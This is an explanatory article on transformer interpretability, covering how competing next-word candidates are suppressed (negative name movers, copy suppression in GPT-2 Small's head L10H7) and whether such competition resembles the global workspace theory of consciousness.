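# Suppression and Competition Between Candidate Representations Inside Transformers

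## How a transformer represents several possible next words at once

A transformer language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. While computing these probabilities, the network usually represents more than one plausible continuation. After "The Colosseum is in", for example, both "Rome" and "Italy" would fit. Some parts of the network raise one candidate's score while others lower another's, and the highest-scoring candidate can change before the output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, have traced a number of these competitions to particular components. It is less clear whether the competitions are local adjustments that change only one output, or whether they resemble the competition that, according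 to one theory of consciousness, makes a single content in the brain available to many processes at once.

### From text to scores

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of component in each layer. An attention head carries information between positions in the text. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, mixes their vectors according to those weights, transforms the mixture and adds the result to the current position's vector. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron compares the vector with a pattern stored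 in its input weights, and the closeness of the match determines how strongly the neuron adds its output vector.

The important word is "adds". No component overwrites the vector at a position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their account of transformers on this fact, and they call the running vector the residual stream. It does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so that at the end

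final stream = token's starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers.

The last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final stream into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It holds one direction per token, and the token's logit is the dot product of the stream with that direction (the two lists are multiplied number by number and the products are added). The softmax function then converts the logits to probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over the whole vocabulary.

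Because the stream is a sum and the dot product is linear, the logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define a component's term as its direct effect, which is how far its output points in the word's direction, excluding any effect that output has through later components. The sum is approximate because the network rescales the stream just before the unembedding. The terms add up if one treats the scale as fixed for the given text, but the rescaling can itself shift the balance between candidates.

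### Two words and three components

Suppose the stream has only two numbers and starts at (0, 0). The unembedding direction is (2, 1) for "Rome" and (1, 2) for "Italy". Three components, A, B and C, write to the stream in that order. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out rescaling.

| Component | Vector it adds | Direct effect on "Rome" | Direct effect on "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | +2 | +1 |
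| B | (0, 1.5) | +1.5 | +3 |
| C | (0.5, −1) | 0 | −1.5 |
| Sum | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.5 |

After A and B write to it, the stream is at (1, 1.5), which gives "Italy" a logit of 4 and "Rome" a logit of 3.5. If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, softmax would give "Italy" 62% and "Rome" 38%. C then writes its vector, which lowers the logit of "Italy" by 1.5 and leaves that of "Rome" unchanged, so the probability of "Rome" rises to 73%. Lowering one candidate's logit without changing the other's is the simplest form of suppression.

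The final vector still gives "Italy" a logit of 2.5. The stream never held one word instead of the other, because a single vector can point partly towards many words. Each component moves the vector a little towards some words and away from others.

The toy case has as many numbers as words, but real networks have far fewer numbers than words. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, 50,257 tokens share a stream of 1,600 numbers, according to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. The directions must therefore overlap, so the candidates can't be fully independent. A push towards one word also raises words with similar directions, much as A, in the table, mainly raises "Rome" but also raises "Italy".

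Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a logit of zero means nothing on its own. Rushing and Nanda shift the logits so that their average over the vocabulary is zero. A negative direct effect then means that the component lowers a word's logit relative to that of the average token.

A negative direct effect can also come from a component clearing space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, and that space there is probably scarce because a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. They saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by reading a direction and writing its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents such erasure in a four-layer transformer and shows that direct effects can mislead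 where it occurs. If one component writes +2 for a word and a later one erases exactly that, the table shows a strong supporter and a strong suppressor, even though the network may only have used some space and then cleared it. A negative direct effect is therefore a reason to suspect competition, but confirming it takes an experiment.

### Removing and replacing components

The basic experiment is ablation. Researchers replace a component's output with something else, let the later layers run on, and see what changes. There are three common replacements:

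- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. Without C, the toy stream stays at (1, 1.5) and the answer flips to "Italy".
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many texts.
- Resample ablation puts in what the component writes on some other text.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose that C adds (0.5, −1) after every text. Zero ablation then makes C look decisive, while mean ablation changes nothing, because C's average output is the same as its output here. Both results are correct, since C does suppress "Italy" but does so whether or not the text mentions the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for the network. Ferrando and colleagues also worry that zeros can push later layers into states that never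 occur in normal use, in which case the experiment measures damage as well as function.

Ablating a component measures its total effect on the logit, which includes both its direct effect and the effect of any changes it causes in later components. The total and direct effects would be equal if no later component depended on the ablated component's output. Rushing and Nanda report that they rarely match in practice, often because later components partly make up for the loss.

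Activation patching is the more precise tool, and resample ablation is one version of it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but replaces one activation, such as the output of a particular MLP layer, with the saved version. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that layer carried information about which landmark it was. The researcher repeats this for every layer.

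The pair of texts determines which components a patching experiment can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates the components that track the language. If both texts are about the Colosseum, but one stops just before the name of its city and the other just before the name of its country, patching locates the components that select which fact about the building comes out. In effect, these components determine whether the model outputs "Rome" or "Italy". The experiment can't detect components that respond the same way to both texts, however much they affect the output.

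The direction of the patch also affects what it tests. Putting an altered activation into the normal run shows whether the original was *necessary* for the behaviour, while putting the normal activation into an altered run shows whether it is *sufficient* to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress this distinction. If either of two components can do the job alone, altering just one changes nothing, so a search for necessary components will miss both. A finer variant, path patching, lets the change reach only one chosen later component or the output, so it can separate direct effects from indirect ones.

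Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits as a measure. A component adds a certain amount to a logit regardless of what other components have added, whereas the same +2 in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But the logit difference can hide suppression, because it grows equally whether the right word's logit rises or the wrong word's falls. C raises "Rome" relative to "Italy" by 1.5 entirely by lowering the logit of "Italy", which is visible only in the separate logits.

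Suppressing components complicate the search for a task's circuit, the set of components that together perform the task. Researchers judge a proposed circuit by how much of the network's performance it recovers, but some heads consistently make performance worse. If a circuit omits those heads, it may seem to recover the network's full performance with only half of the helpful components. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

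### Reading the stream before the end

If the unembedding can turn the final stream into scores, one can also apply it to the stream halfway up. This is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT*. Write *h* for the stream after some layer, *U* for the unembedding and *norm* for the rescaling step. Then

real logits = *U* · norm(*h* + everything that later layers add)

logit lens = *U* · norm(*h*)

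*What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the lens as giving the prediction the network would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Applied between B and C in the toy example, it would give 4 for "Italy" and 3.5 for "Rome".

In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the readings often begin as nonsense, become words of roughly the right sort, and then converge on the final prediction. After "an aut" in a sentence about GPT-3, the middle layers ranked an ending that makes "autoreceptor" highest, but the output settled on the one that makes "autoregressive". After "model with 175", "million" ranked high early on, but the network finally predicted a comma; the text continued with "billion". The final prediction was often near the top by the middle layers, though the order of the leading candidates still changed after that. As in the toy table, several words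 have high scores in one vector, and later layers change their order.

The post also warns against reading too much into a word's absence under the lens. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", yet the lens ranks the word low until the very last layers. The information must have been somewhere in the model, but the lens shows only what already lies along the output directions. How far the lens can be trusted in the earlier layers is a separate question.

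To study what an activation vector represents besides possible next words, researchers often use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to rebuild an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features match a recognisable concept. Researchers at Anthropic used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Researchers can ablate or boost a feature just as they can a head.

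### Why suppression brings up the global workspace

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, aims to explain why some of what the brain processes is consciously accessible, meaning that a person can report it, remember it and act on it, while most of it is not. In Dehaene's summary (*Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, 2026), many different specialised processors work in parallel, for faces, spatial orientation and so on. At any moment, a single coalition of them gets its output into a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts that output to all the other processors. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) sets out the version that links the workspace to a network of neurons with long-range connections. In this version, content enters the workspace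 through "ignition", in which the workspace neurons that code for it suddenly become active together and the activity of the other workspace neurons is inhibited.

On this theory, the brain suppresses other contents when one gains access to the workspace. Dehaene describes an early computer simulation of the Stroop test, in which a person must name the colour of the ink while the letters spell a different colour. In the simulation, workspace neurons amplify the ink colour and suppress the word, much as component C pushes "Italy" below "Rome". The likeness is stronger because every layer of a transformer reads from and writes to a shared channel, where space seems to be limited.

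*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) argues that language models keep a small set of internal representations that they can report and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. The paper reports some competition for access to this set but leaves open whether it resembles the sharp ignition seen in the brain.

The likeness could easily be superficial. Every later layer can read the stream, but many of them may not use what a given component wrote there. Suppose C sits in the very last layer, where it lowers the logit of "Italy" and changes the answer. C then determines which word comes out, but it cannot have blocked any other process from using "Italy", because no later components remain. If C had acted twenty layers earlier, the same −1.5 might have cut "Italy" off from dozens of later components or made no difference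 to any of them, and its direct effect would be the same number in both cases.

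## What would count as competition for global access

Researchers would describe C's effect on "Italy" as competition wherever C sits in the network, but they use that word for arrangements that work quite differently. Workspace theory describes only one of them, so it helps to separate them before looking at the evidence.

### Five kinds of competition

The simplest kind is subtraction from one logit, as C does to "Italy". C would still subtract 1.5 from the logit for "Italy" even if all the support for "Rome" vanished. The two words don't interact until the network compares their scores at the end.

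In mutual inhibition, two representations weaken each other, each in proportion to its own strength. Suppose that two candidates, *a* and *b*, receive inputs of 10 and 8, and that each loses *w* times the other's activity:

*a* = max(0, 10 − *w* · *b*)

*b* = max(0, 8 − *w* · *a*)

With *w* = 0.5, the pair settles at *a* = 8 and *b* = 4, so a narrow lead grows to two to one. With *w* = 1.5, the pair has two stable outcomes. Either *a* ends at 10 and *b* at 0, or *b* ends at 8 and *a* at 0, depending on which got ahead first. Mutual inhibition can therefore produce an all-or-none winner between two units even when no other part of the network uses their outputs.

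Normalization divides each candidate's strength by the total for its group. Strengths of 10 and 8 become 0.56 and 0.44. Adding a third candidate with a strength of 18 lowers them to 0.28 and 0.22, even if it is unrelated to the first two. But the ratio between the first two is still 10 to 8, and neither is excluded.

Choice at the final readout means outputting the word with the highest score. A losing candidate can keep its full strength until then, and earlier components may already have used it.

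The last kind is competition for entry to a limited shared resource. Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) describe it as a repeating cycle in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, a preprint that turns workspace theory into six markers. Several processes offer candidates, a selection mechanism admits at most *k* of them to a shared state, and the rest can't gain comparable influence during that cycle. If *k* is 1, a candidate with strength 8 loses to one with strength 10 and misses the chance to influence every process that reads the shared state.

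Any of the simpler kinds of competition could help make such a selection. The review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness* reports that in simulations of the neuronal workspace, the inhibition that accompanies ignition prevents several contents from igniting at once. Finding inhibition in a network therefore doesn't settle whether the competition is local. That depends on whether the losing representation loses global access or only its influence on part of the network.

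### Criteria from workspace theory

James Newman, of the Colorado Neurological Institute, traces the theory to artificial intelligence systems in which many sub-processors posted partial solutions to a common working memory, where coalitions of them competed and cooperated. Baars and Franklin (2003) keep competition in their short list of the theory's assumptions, one of which is that the workspace can also bring together many "competing and cooperating" input networks.

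Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, propose to assess AI systems by deriving indicators from theories of consciousness. Their work yields four indicators for workspace theory, each more demanding than the last:

- specialised systems that can work in parallel;
- a workspace of limited capacity, with a bottleneck and selective attention;
- broadcast to all the specialised systems;
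- attention that depends on the system's current state, so that the workspace can call on different systems in turn during a complex task.

Together, these texts support five criteria for competition for global access. A network would have to meet all five in the same shared state, because a tight limit in one place and wide availability in another wouldn't constitute a workspace.

**Displacement** requires that contents push each other out because capacity is limited, not just because their meanings conflict. "Paris" and "Rome" exclude each other as answers to the same question in any system that answers sensibly, whether or not it has a workspace. A researcher could instead test unrelated contents by asking a model to keep a fruit in mind while it reads a text, then adding a river, a composer and so on. After each addition, the researcher would check how strongly the model represents the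 fruit and whether it can still use it. The model meets the criterion if the fruit drops out once the list reaches a certain length, even though the other items are unrelated to it. It fails if only contradictory contents displace each other, while unrelated ones accumulate.

A test for competition needs to control for general overload, which can make a network worse at everything even if representations aren't competing to enter the workspace. Tait and colleagues require that a workspace, when full, keep some contents and drop others by priority, such as relevance to the goal. Global workspace theory requires the workspace to have limited capacity, but the size of the limit is disputed. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe a bottleneck that can attend to only one representation at a time, while *The evolutionary origins of the Global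 Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* allows a small number of items.

In a competition for global access, the winning representation must become available to many different processes, and the losing one must become unavailable to all of them. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes a summary by Dehaene and Naccache that names some of these processes in the brain: perceptual categorization, long-term memorization, evaluation and intentional action. In a language model, a test would use several tasks that depend on the same content. Suppose a passage activates representations of both a city and a composer, and the city wins. The researcher asks the model to name the content, translate it, or compare it with something else, and then replaces the city with the composer in the shared state. All the answers should change, while the components that produced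 the two candidates should behave much as before.

If the swap changes only the next word, the contest is local. The model would also fail this criterion if the losing composer still guided the translation as effectively as the winner. Being able to decode the loser from the activations would not count against a workspace, because a network can hold information that it doesn't use, and workspace theory expects losers to persist in the circuits that produced them. Of the five criteria, this one is closest to the theory's definition of access, and every version of the theory requires at least that the winner affect more than the next word.

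In the neuronal version of the theory, global access has a threshold that a content either crosses or does not. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* gives three conditions for conscious vision: visual areas must explicitly code the content, their activity must reach a minimal strength and duration, and the activity must then ignite into a self-sustaining, brain-wide state.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) propose a matching experiment for a model that can process images. The researcher shows it one image at many levels of contrast. Activity in the early layers should rise steadily with contrast, while the content should appear abruptly in the proposed workspace. At the threshold, repeated runs should fall into two groups, one with the content and one without it. Identical inputs normally produce identical activations, so the runs would need small differences, such as added noise.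 A steady rise throughout would falsify the criterion. A jump in the output probabilities alone wouldn't satisfy it, because softmax can produce one from a modest change in logits.

None of the four indicators requires a threshold, so a network in which representations gain global access gradually could have a workspace in the broader sense but lack the ignition that the neuronal version of the theory predicts.

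**Task bias.** The system's goal must influence which contents enter the shared state. Dehaene and Naccache (2001), in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, make attention a prerequisite of consciousness, and the last of the four indicators requires attention that depends on the system's state. To test this in a language model, one could put different instructions before the same passage, such as "look out for cities" and "look out for dates", and examine the shared state partway through the passage. The instructions have to come first because attention heads can't attend to later tokens. The model fails this criterion if the same contents enter under both instructions and the instruction only affects which one the model finally mentions. Tait and colleagues also exclude rules such as "the latest content wins", which select something but ignore the goal.

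How much attention the theory should require is open to dispute. Mashour and colleagues discuss studies in which a cue draws people's attention to a location even though they don't consciously see the cue. In their model, ignition can occur spontaneously at rest. A task should therefore be able to bias the competition, but it needn't drive every case of global access.

Contents from different sources must compete for the same limited capacity. In a model that handles both images and text, retaining an image should make it harder to retain a number, roughly as much as retaining a second number would. If images interfere only with other images, and numbers only with other numbers, the model has separate stores with separate limits. Global workspace theory requires a shared limit because the workspace is meant to connect specialised systems. It is harder to say what counts as a separate source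 in a network whose components all write to one residual stream.

### How sharp is access in people?

The threshold criterion has the most human data behind it, but the data are disputed. Mashour and colleagues use simulations of spiking neurons arranged in four levels to describe how the sharp step could arise. A stimulus first sends a brief wave of activity up through the levels, whose size and length depend on the input. Slower connections then carry activity back down and amplify the signals that set them off. If the wave is strong enough, this loop sustains itself and the relevant part of the network locks into a lasting state; otherwise, the wave dies away.

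To look for such a step in the brain, experimenters often show the same faint or masked stimulus many times and compare the trials on which people notice it with those on which they don't. The first 200 milliseconds of brain activity can be fully intact even when the stimulus goes unnoticed. The recordings diverge at around 200 to 300 milliseconds, when activity spreads strongly to the prefrontal and parietal cortex on trials where people notice the stimulus. Mashour and colleagues report this late divergence for sights and sounds. One of the studies they review, by Sanchez and colleagues (2019), found a pattern that also held for touch. This suggests that several senses share a process, but a shared pattern of activity doesn't prove that the senses compete for the same capacity.

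Recordings from monkeys show where the signal from an unnoticed stimulus is lost. In an experiment by van Vugt and colleagues (2018), which Mashour and colleagues review in detail, monkeys watched for a weak visual stimulus. They moved their eyes to it if they saw it and to a fixed default location if they didn't. The researchers recorded from the visual areas V1 and V4 and from the prefrontal cortex. Missed stimuli still activated the visual areas, sometimes strongly, but led only to brief, fading activity in the prefrontal cortex. Detected stimuli produced a sudden, strong and lasting prefrontal response. The same kind of response appeared when the monkeys reported a stimulus that wasn't there. When the monkeys missed a stimulus, its signal tended to be lost between V1 and V4 if the stimulus was very weak, and between V4 and the prefrontal cortex if it was stronger.

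Sorting trials by report can produce a gap between the averages by itself. Suppose that an internal signal varies from trial to trial in a bell curve around zero, and that the animal reports a stimulus whenever the signal is above zero. The average signal will be 0.8 standard deviations above zero on the "seen" trials and 0.8 below it on the "unseen" trials, although the signal has no step. Averages can also hide a real step, since a mixture of full responses and failures may look like a moderate response. The distribution of single-trial responses at one fixed stimulus strength is better evidence. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) cite Sergent and colleagues (2021) for the finding that, at threshold, the same stimulus can produce two separate groups of brain responses. According to that study's title, the signature is "independent of report", which makes it stronger evidence than the prefrontal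 jump in monkeys that reported by eye movement, where choosing a response could contribute to the jump.

Evidence for a bottleneck comes from cases where two stimuli arrive close together. In the attentional blink, people watching a rapid sequence often miss a second target that soon follows the first. *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior* sets out the workspace explanation, in which the workspace is the bottleneck and widespread brain activity marks the second target's entry when people do report it. A missed stimulus can evidently still leave a usable sensory trace outside the workspace, though. Mashour and colleagues describe experiments in which a cue given as late as 900 milliseconds after a faint flash could still make people perceive it.

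Other findings leave room for a more gradual account. Unseen stimuli can produce a slowly decaying series of brain responses that sometimes lasts more than a second, so a good deal of processing varies in strength without ignition. Researchers also disagree about which brain response marks access. Dehaene and his colleagues had favoured a late wave called the P3b, but an earlier wave, which peaks at about 260 milliseconds and lasts about 200, also distinguishes seen from unseen stimuli. In experiments by Pitts and colleagues, stimuli that didn't matter for the task produced the earlier wave but not the P3b, even though people reported having seen them.

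If the earlier wave marks access, the late jump might reflect what people do after perceiving something, such as deciding on an answer. A yes-or-no decision can turn a gradual percept into an all-or-none response. Defenders of the P3b as a marker of access can reply that the irrelevant stimuli were available to people but not accessed. Mashour and colleagues consider the matter unresolved.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026) accept that workspace contents vary in intensity and insist only that presence is all-or-none. A faint content in a network's shared state is therefore compatible with their claim, but a continuous transition from absence to presence would contradict it.

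### The retina, two rival pictures and an image classifier

Lateral inhibition in the retina is a clear example of competition that is not for global access. Light on one patch of the retina makes neighbouring patches respond less, which sharpens edges in the image. The effect is graded, and the weaker signal usually still reaches the brain. Which signals compete depends on their distance across the retina, so two distant patches hardly affect each other, and all the signals come from one source, light. Lateral inhibition therefore does not meet the criteria of displacement by limited capacity, a threshold and a common resource, and it can favour one patch over another without a current task.

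The broadcast criterion can mislead, because an early filter can deprive many processes of a content without being a workspace. If the retina removes a detail completely, for example, every later visual process loses it, because the optic nerve is the only route to them. A researcher therefore has to show that the content could have entered the workspace but lost its place to another content.

Binocular rivalry comes much closer to competition for global access. When each eye sees a different picture, people tend to see one picture for a few seconds and then the other. Mashour and colleagues cite recordings by Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2012) from monkeys that watched such displays. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex tracked the picture the monkey was currently perceiving, so that picture reached an area that the theory treats as central to the workspace. The monkeys did not have to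 respond, which rules out reporting as the explanation.

But the two pictures also conflict because they occupy the same place in the visual field. Mutual inhibition within the visual system could suppress one of them before anything competes for the workspace. In the equations above, with *w* = 1.5, each candidate can hold the other at zero, and slow fatigue in the winner would let the two alternate. To show that limited capacity excludes the losing picture, an experiment would need to find that unrelated content, such as a sound, can displace a picture in the same way. Rivalry meets much of the broadcast criterion, but by itself it doesn't prove displacement or a common resource.

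An ordinary image classifier with a softmax output has a winning label but does not broadcast it, because no further process in the classifier uses the result. Suppose a photograph contains both a cat and a dog, and the classifier gives each a logit of 4. If these are the only two labels, each gets a probability of 50%. Raising the dog's logit to 6 cuts the cat's probability to 12%, but the cat's logit is still 4 and the activity in earlier layers that detected the cat is unchanged. The drop in probability resembles displacement because both animals can appear in the same photograph, and their labels compete only because the probabilities must add up to 100%. However, the probabilities shift smoothly with the logits.

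## Attention heads and neurons that suppress a predicted word

In the image classifier, the cat's probability fell only because the dog's logit rose. Language models also contain components that lower a word's own logit. At least one does so most strongly when earlier layers favour that word, even if the word is correct.

### Heads that write against the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, since John is giving the drink. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

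GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the last position, where it steers the attention of later heads away from "John".
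3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The second step is already a form of suppression, but it works by keeping "John" from being copied, not by lowering its logit afterwards. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The results roughly fit a simple sum:

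logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal counts as +1 when original and −1 when reversed. With both reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

To confirm that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

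Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but write in the opposite direction. (The first number is the layer, counting from zero, and the second is the head.) Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers. With the sign of their output flipped, they pass the same copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. With every head outside it set to an average value, the 26-head circuit produces a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing both negative name movers improves this to 4.07.

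Training adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next word more probable, so one would expect it to weaken any head that consistently lowers the right word's probability. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model "hedge", which would limit the penalty for confident mistakes. The penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and it grows steeply as *p* approaches zero. Suppose that copying an earlier name is right 80% of the time, and that one other word is right in the remaining cases. A model that always gives the copied name 99% and the other word 1% has an average penalty of 0.93. A model that gives them 80% and 20% has an average penalty of 0.50, even though its penalty is slightly higher whenever the copied name is right.

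The indirect object task can't show whether such a hedge helps, because copying "Mary" is correct in every sentence, so any head that discourages copying will look harmful. Researchers had to look at other text to find out what the negative name movers are for.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. On the second pass, most of the name movers helped predict the next token, while the negative name movers lowered its logit, so these heads evidently do not depend on names to have these effects.

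Repeated random text is also the standard test for induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came next, and makes the model more likely to output that token again. After "A B … A", it raises the probability of "B". Large models also contain heads that do the same search but lower the probability of "B", which later researchers call anti-induction heads.

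McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, scored heads from several models on how much they suppressed the right name and how much they suppressed a repeated token. Among the heads that did both, the two scores correlated strongly. In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 (L10H7 in the paper) ranked first on both. They concluded that anti-induction heads and negative name movers show the same behaviour, which they call copy suppression.

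### Copy suppression in head L10H7

Take the phrase "All's fair in love and". At the position of "and", the process has three steps:

1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", a word that has already appeared.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. L10H7 writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". The probability of "war" then rises, even if its own logit doesn't change.

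The same steps occur in the indirect object task. The name mover heads raise the logit for "Mary", and L10H7 lowers it because "Mary" already appears in the text. This makes the output worse here only because the copied word is the correct answer.

McDougall and colleagues looked for this behaviour in OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 had its largest effect, which account for half of the head's benefit to the model. They counted a case as copy suppression if the logit lens ranked a word from the context among the model's top ten candidates, that word was one of the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and it was among the ten tokens the head lowered most. 80% of the sampled cases met all three conditions. In one case, a sentence about "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords" had already mentioned Adobe, and the model favoured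 repeating "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords".

These cases come from the text where the head matters most, so they might not be typical. The researchers therefore also examined the head's weights, which don't depend on a choice of text. An attention head has two largely separate parts. Its output-value matrix determines what it writes when it attends to a token, while its query-key matrix determines which tokens it attends to. To test the first part, McDougall and colleagues calculated how attending to each token in the vocabulary would change the logit of every token. With an invented vocabulary of three words, the result might look like this:

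| Change in the logit of | Head attends to "love" | Head attends to "war" | Head attends to "Adobe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | −3.0 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| "war" | −0.5 | −2.6 | +0.1 |
| "Adobe" | +0.3 | +0.1 | −2.8 |

Each column of the matrix shows the effect of attending to one word. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the most negative number in each column should lie on the diagonal, where the attended word and the affected word are the same. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2 Small's real vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column of about 50,000. For 98.86%, it is in the most negative 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

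The pattern also holds on real text. In 78.24% of cases where L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. Often it suppressed a closely related token most. In a passage about private "prisons", for example, the word that needed suppressing was "prison". McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a word together with its variants, such as plurals and capitalized forms.

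The query-key analysis produces a second table of the same size. Each row is a word the model might be predicting, represented by its unembedding direction, and each column is a word in the text. Each entry shows how strongly the head would attend to the column's word when the model is predicting the row's word. If the head performs copy suppression, the largest entry in the row for "love" should be in the column for "love". The largest entry is on the diagonal in 95.72% of rows.

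When the current token is "and" but the model is predicting "love", L10H7 attends mainly to "love". The diagonal pattern alone doesn't show that the head responds to predictions. GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to turn its final residual stream into logits, so the head might attend to any earlier token that resembles the current one. McDougall and colleagues tested this by representing the row words as the model represents input tokens, instead of words it is about to predict, and the diagonal pattern became much weaker.

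### What the figure of 76.9% measures

The weight analyses feed the head one isolated word at a time. McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the head's behaviour on real text is due to copy suppression by removing everything else the head does and measuring how much of its effect remained.

A head's output is an attention-weighted sum of vectors, one for each token it attends to. The researchers reduced this sum in two steps. First, they kept the vectors only from the 5% of tokens in the context that ranked as the most likely next words under the logit lens, and replaced the others with averages. Second, they kept only the component of each remaining vector along the unembedding direction of the token it came from, and only if that component was negative. For "All's fair in love and", this leaves essentially only the part of L10H7's output that lowers the prediction of "love".

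They then compared the output probabilities with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The baseline was a mean ablation of the head's direct effect. Averaging over OpenWebText gives

share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept ÷ divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

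Keeping only copy suppression preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect, meaning that it changed the output 23.1% as much as removing that effect did. On the 1% of predictions where removing the head mattered most, the share preserved rose to 88.1%. Most of the loss came from restricting what the head writes. That restriction alone preserved 81.1% of the effect, whereas restricting only which tokens the head writes about preserved 95.2%.

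The 76.9% figure is stronger evidence about what L10H7 writes than about what triggers it, because the restricted head still uses the attention weights that the intact model computed. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the part of the residual stream that points along each word's unembedding direction, and did not restrict what the head wrote. This recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting an adjustment for each token raised the share to 61%. Some other part of the stream therefore helps direct the head's attention, and the researchers do not know what it represents. They also do not explain precisely when the head suppresses a word or by how much.

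The result also depends on the measure used. The restricted head preserves 82% of L10H7's average effect on the training loss, but only 45% when measured by the size of the change on each prediction, regardless of direction. Many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50% on the divergence measure, though none as high as L10H7, so a score of 50% would be weak evidence that a head mainly performs copy suppression. The case for L10H7 is based on its high score together with the two weight analyses and the examples from real text.

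There is less evidence from other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the query-key test identified two of the three heads that most strongly suppress the correct name. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia uses separate matrices to embed words and to produce logits, so copy suppression can't be solely a by-product of GPT-2 using one matrix for both.

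### When suppression appears in training

McDougall and colleagues offer three possible reasons why such heads form. The heads might reduce overconfidence, correct a crude tendency to copy words from earlier in the text, or cancel a side effect of the shared matrix. If the second explanation is right, the heads should form only after the model has begun to copy, because before then there is nothing to correct.

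Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied this timing on the indirect object task, using Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. All three models got worse at the task before they improved. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in only 31.7% of sentences. Its general ability to predict text kept improving meanwhile. The model rarely ranked either name first among all possible words at this stage, so the dip is in its relative preference between them.

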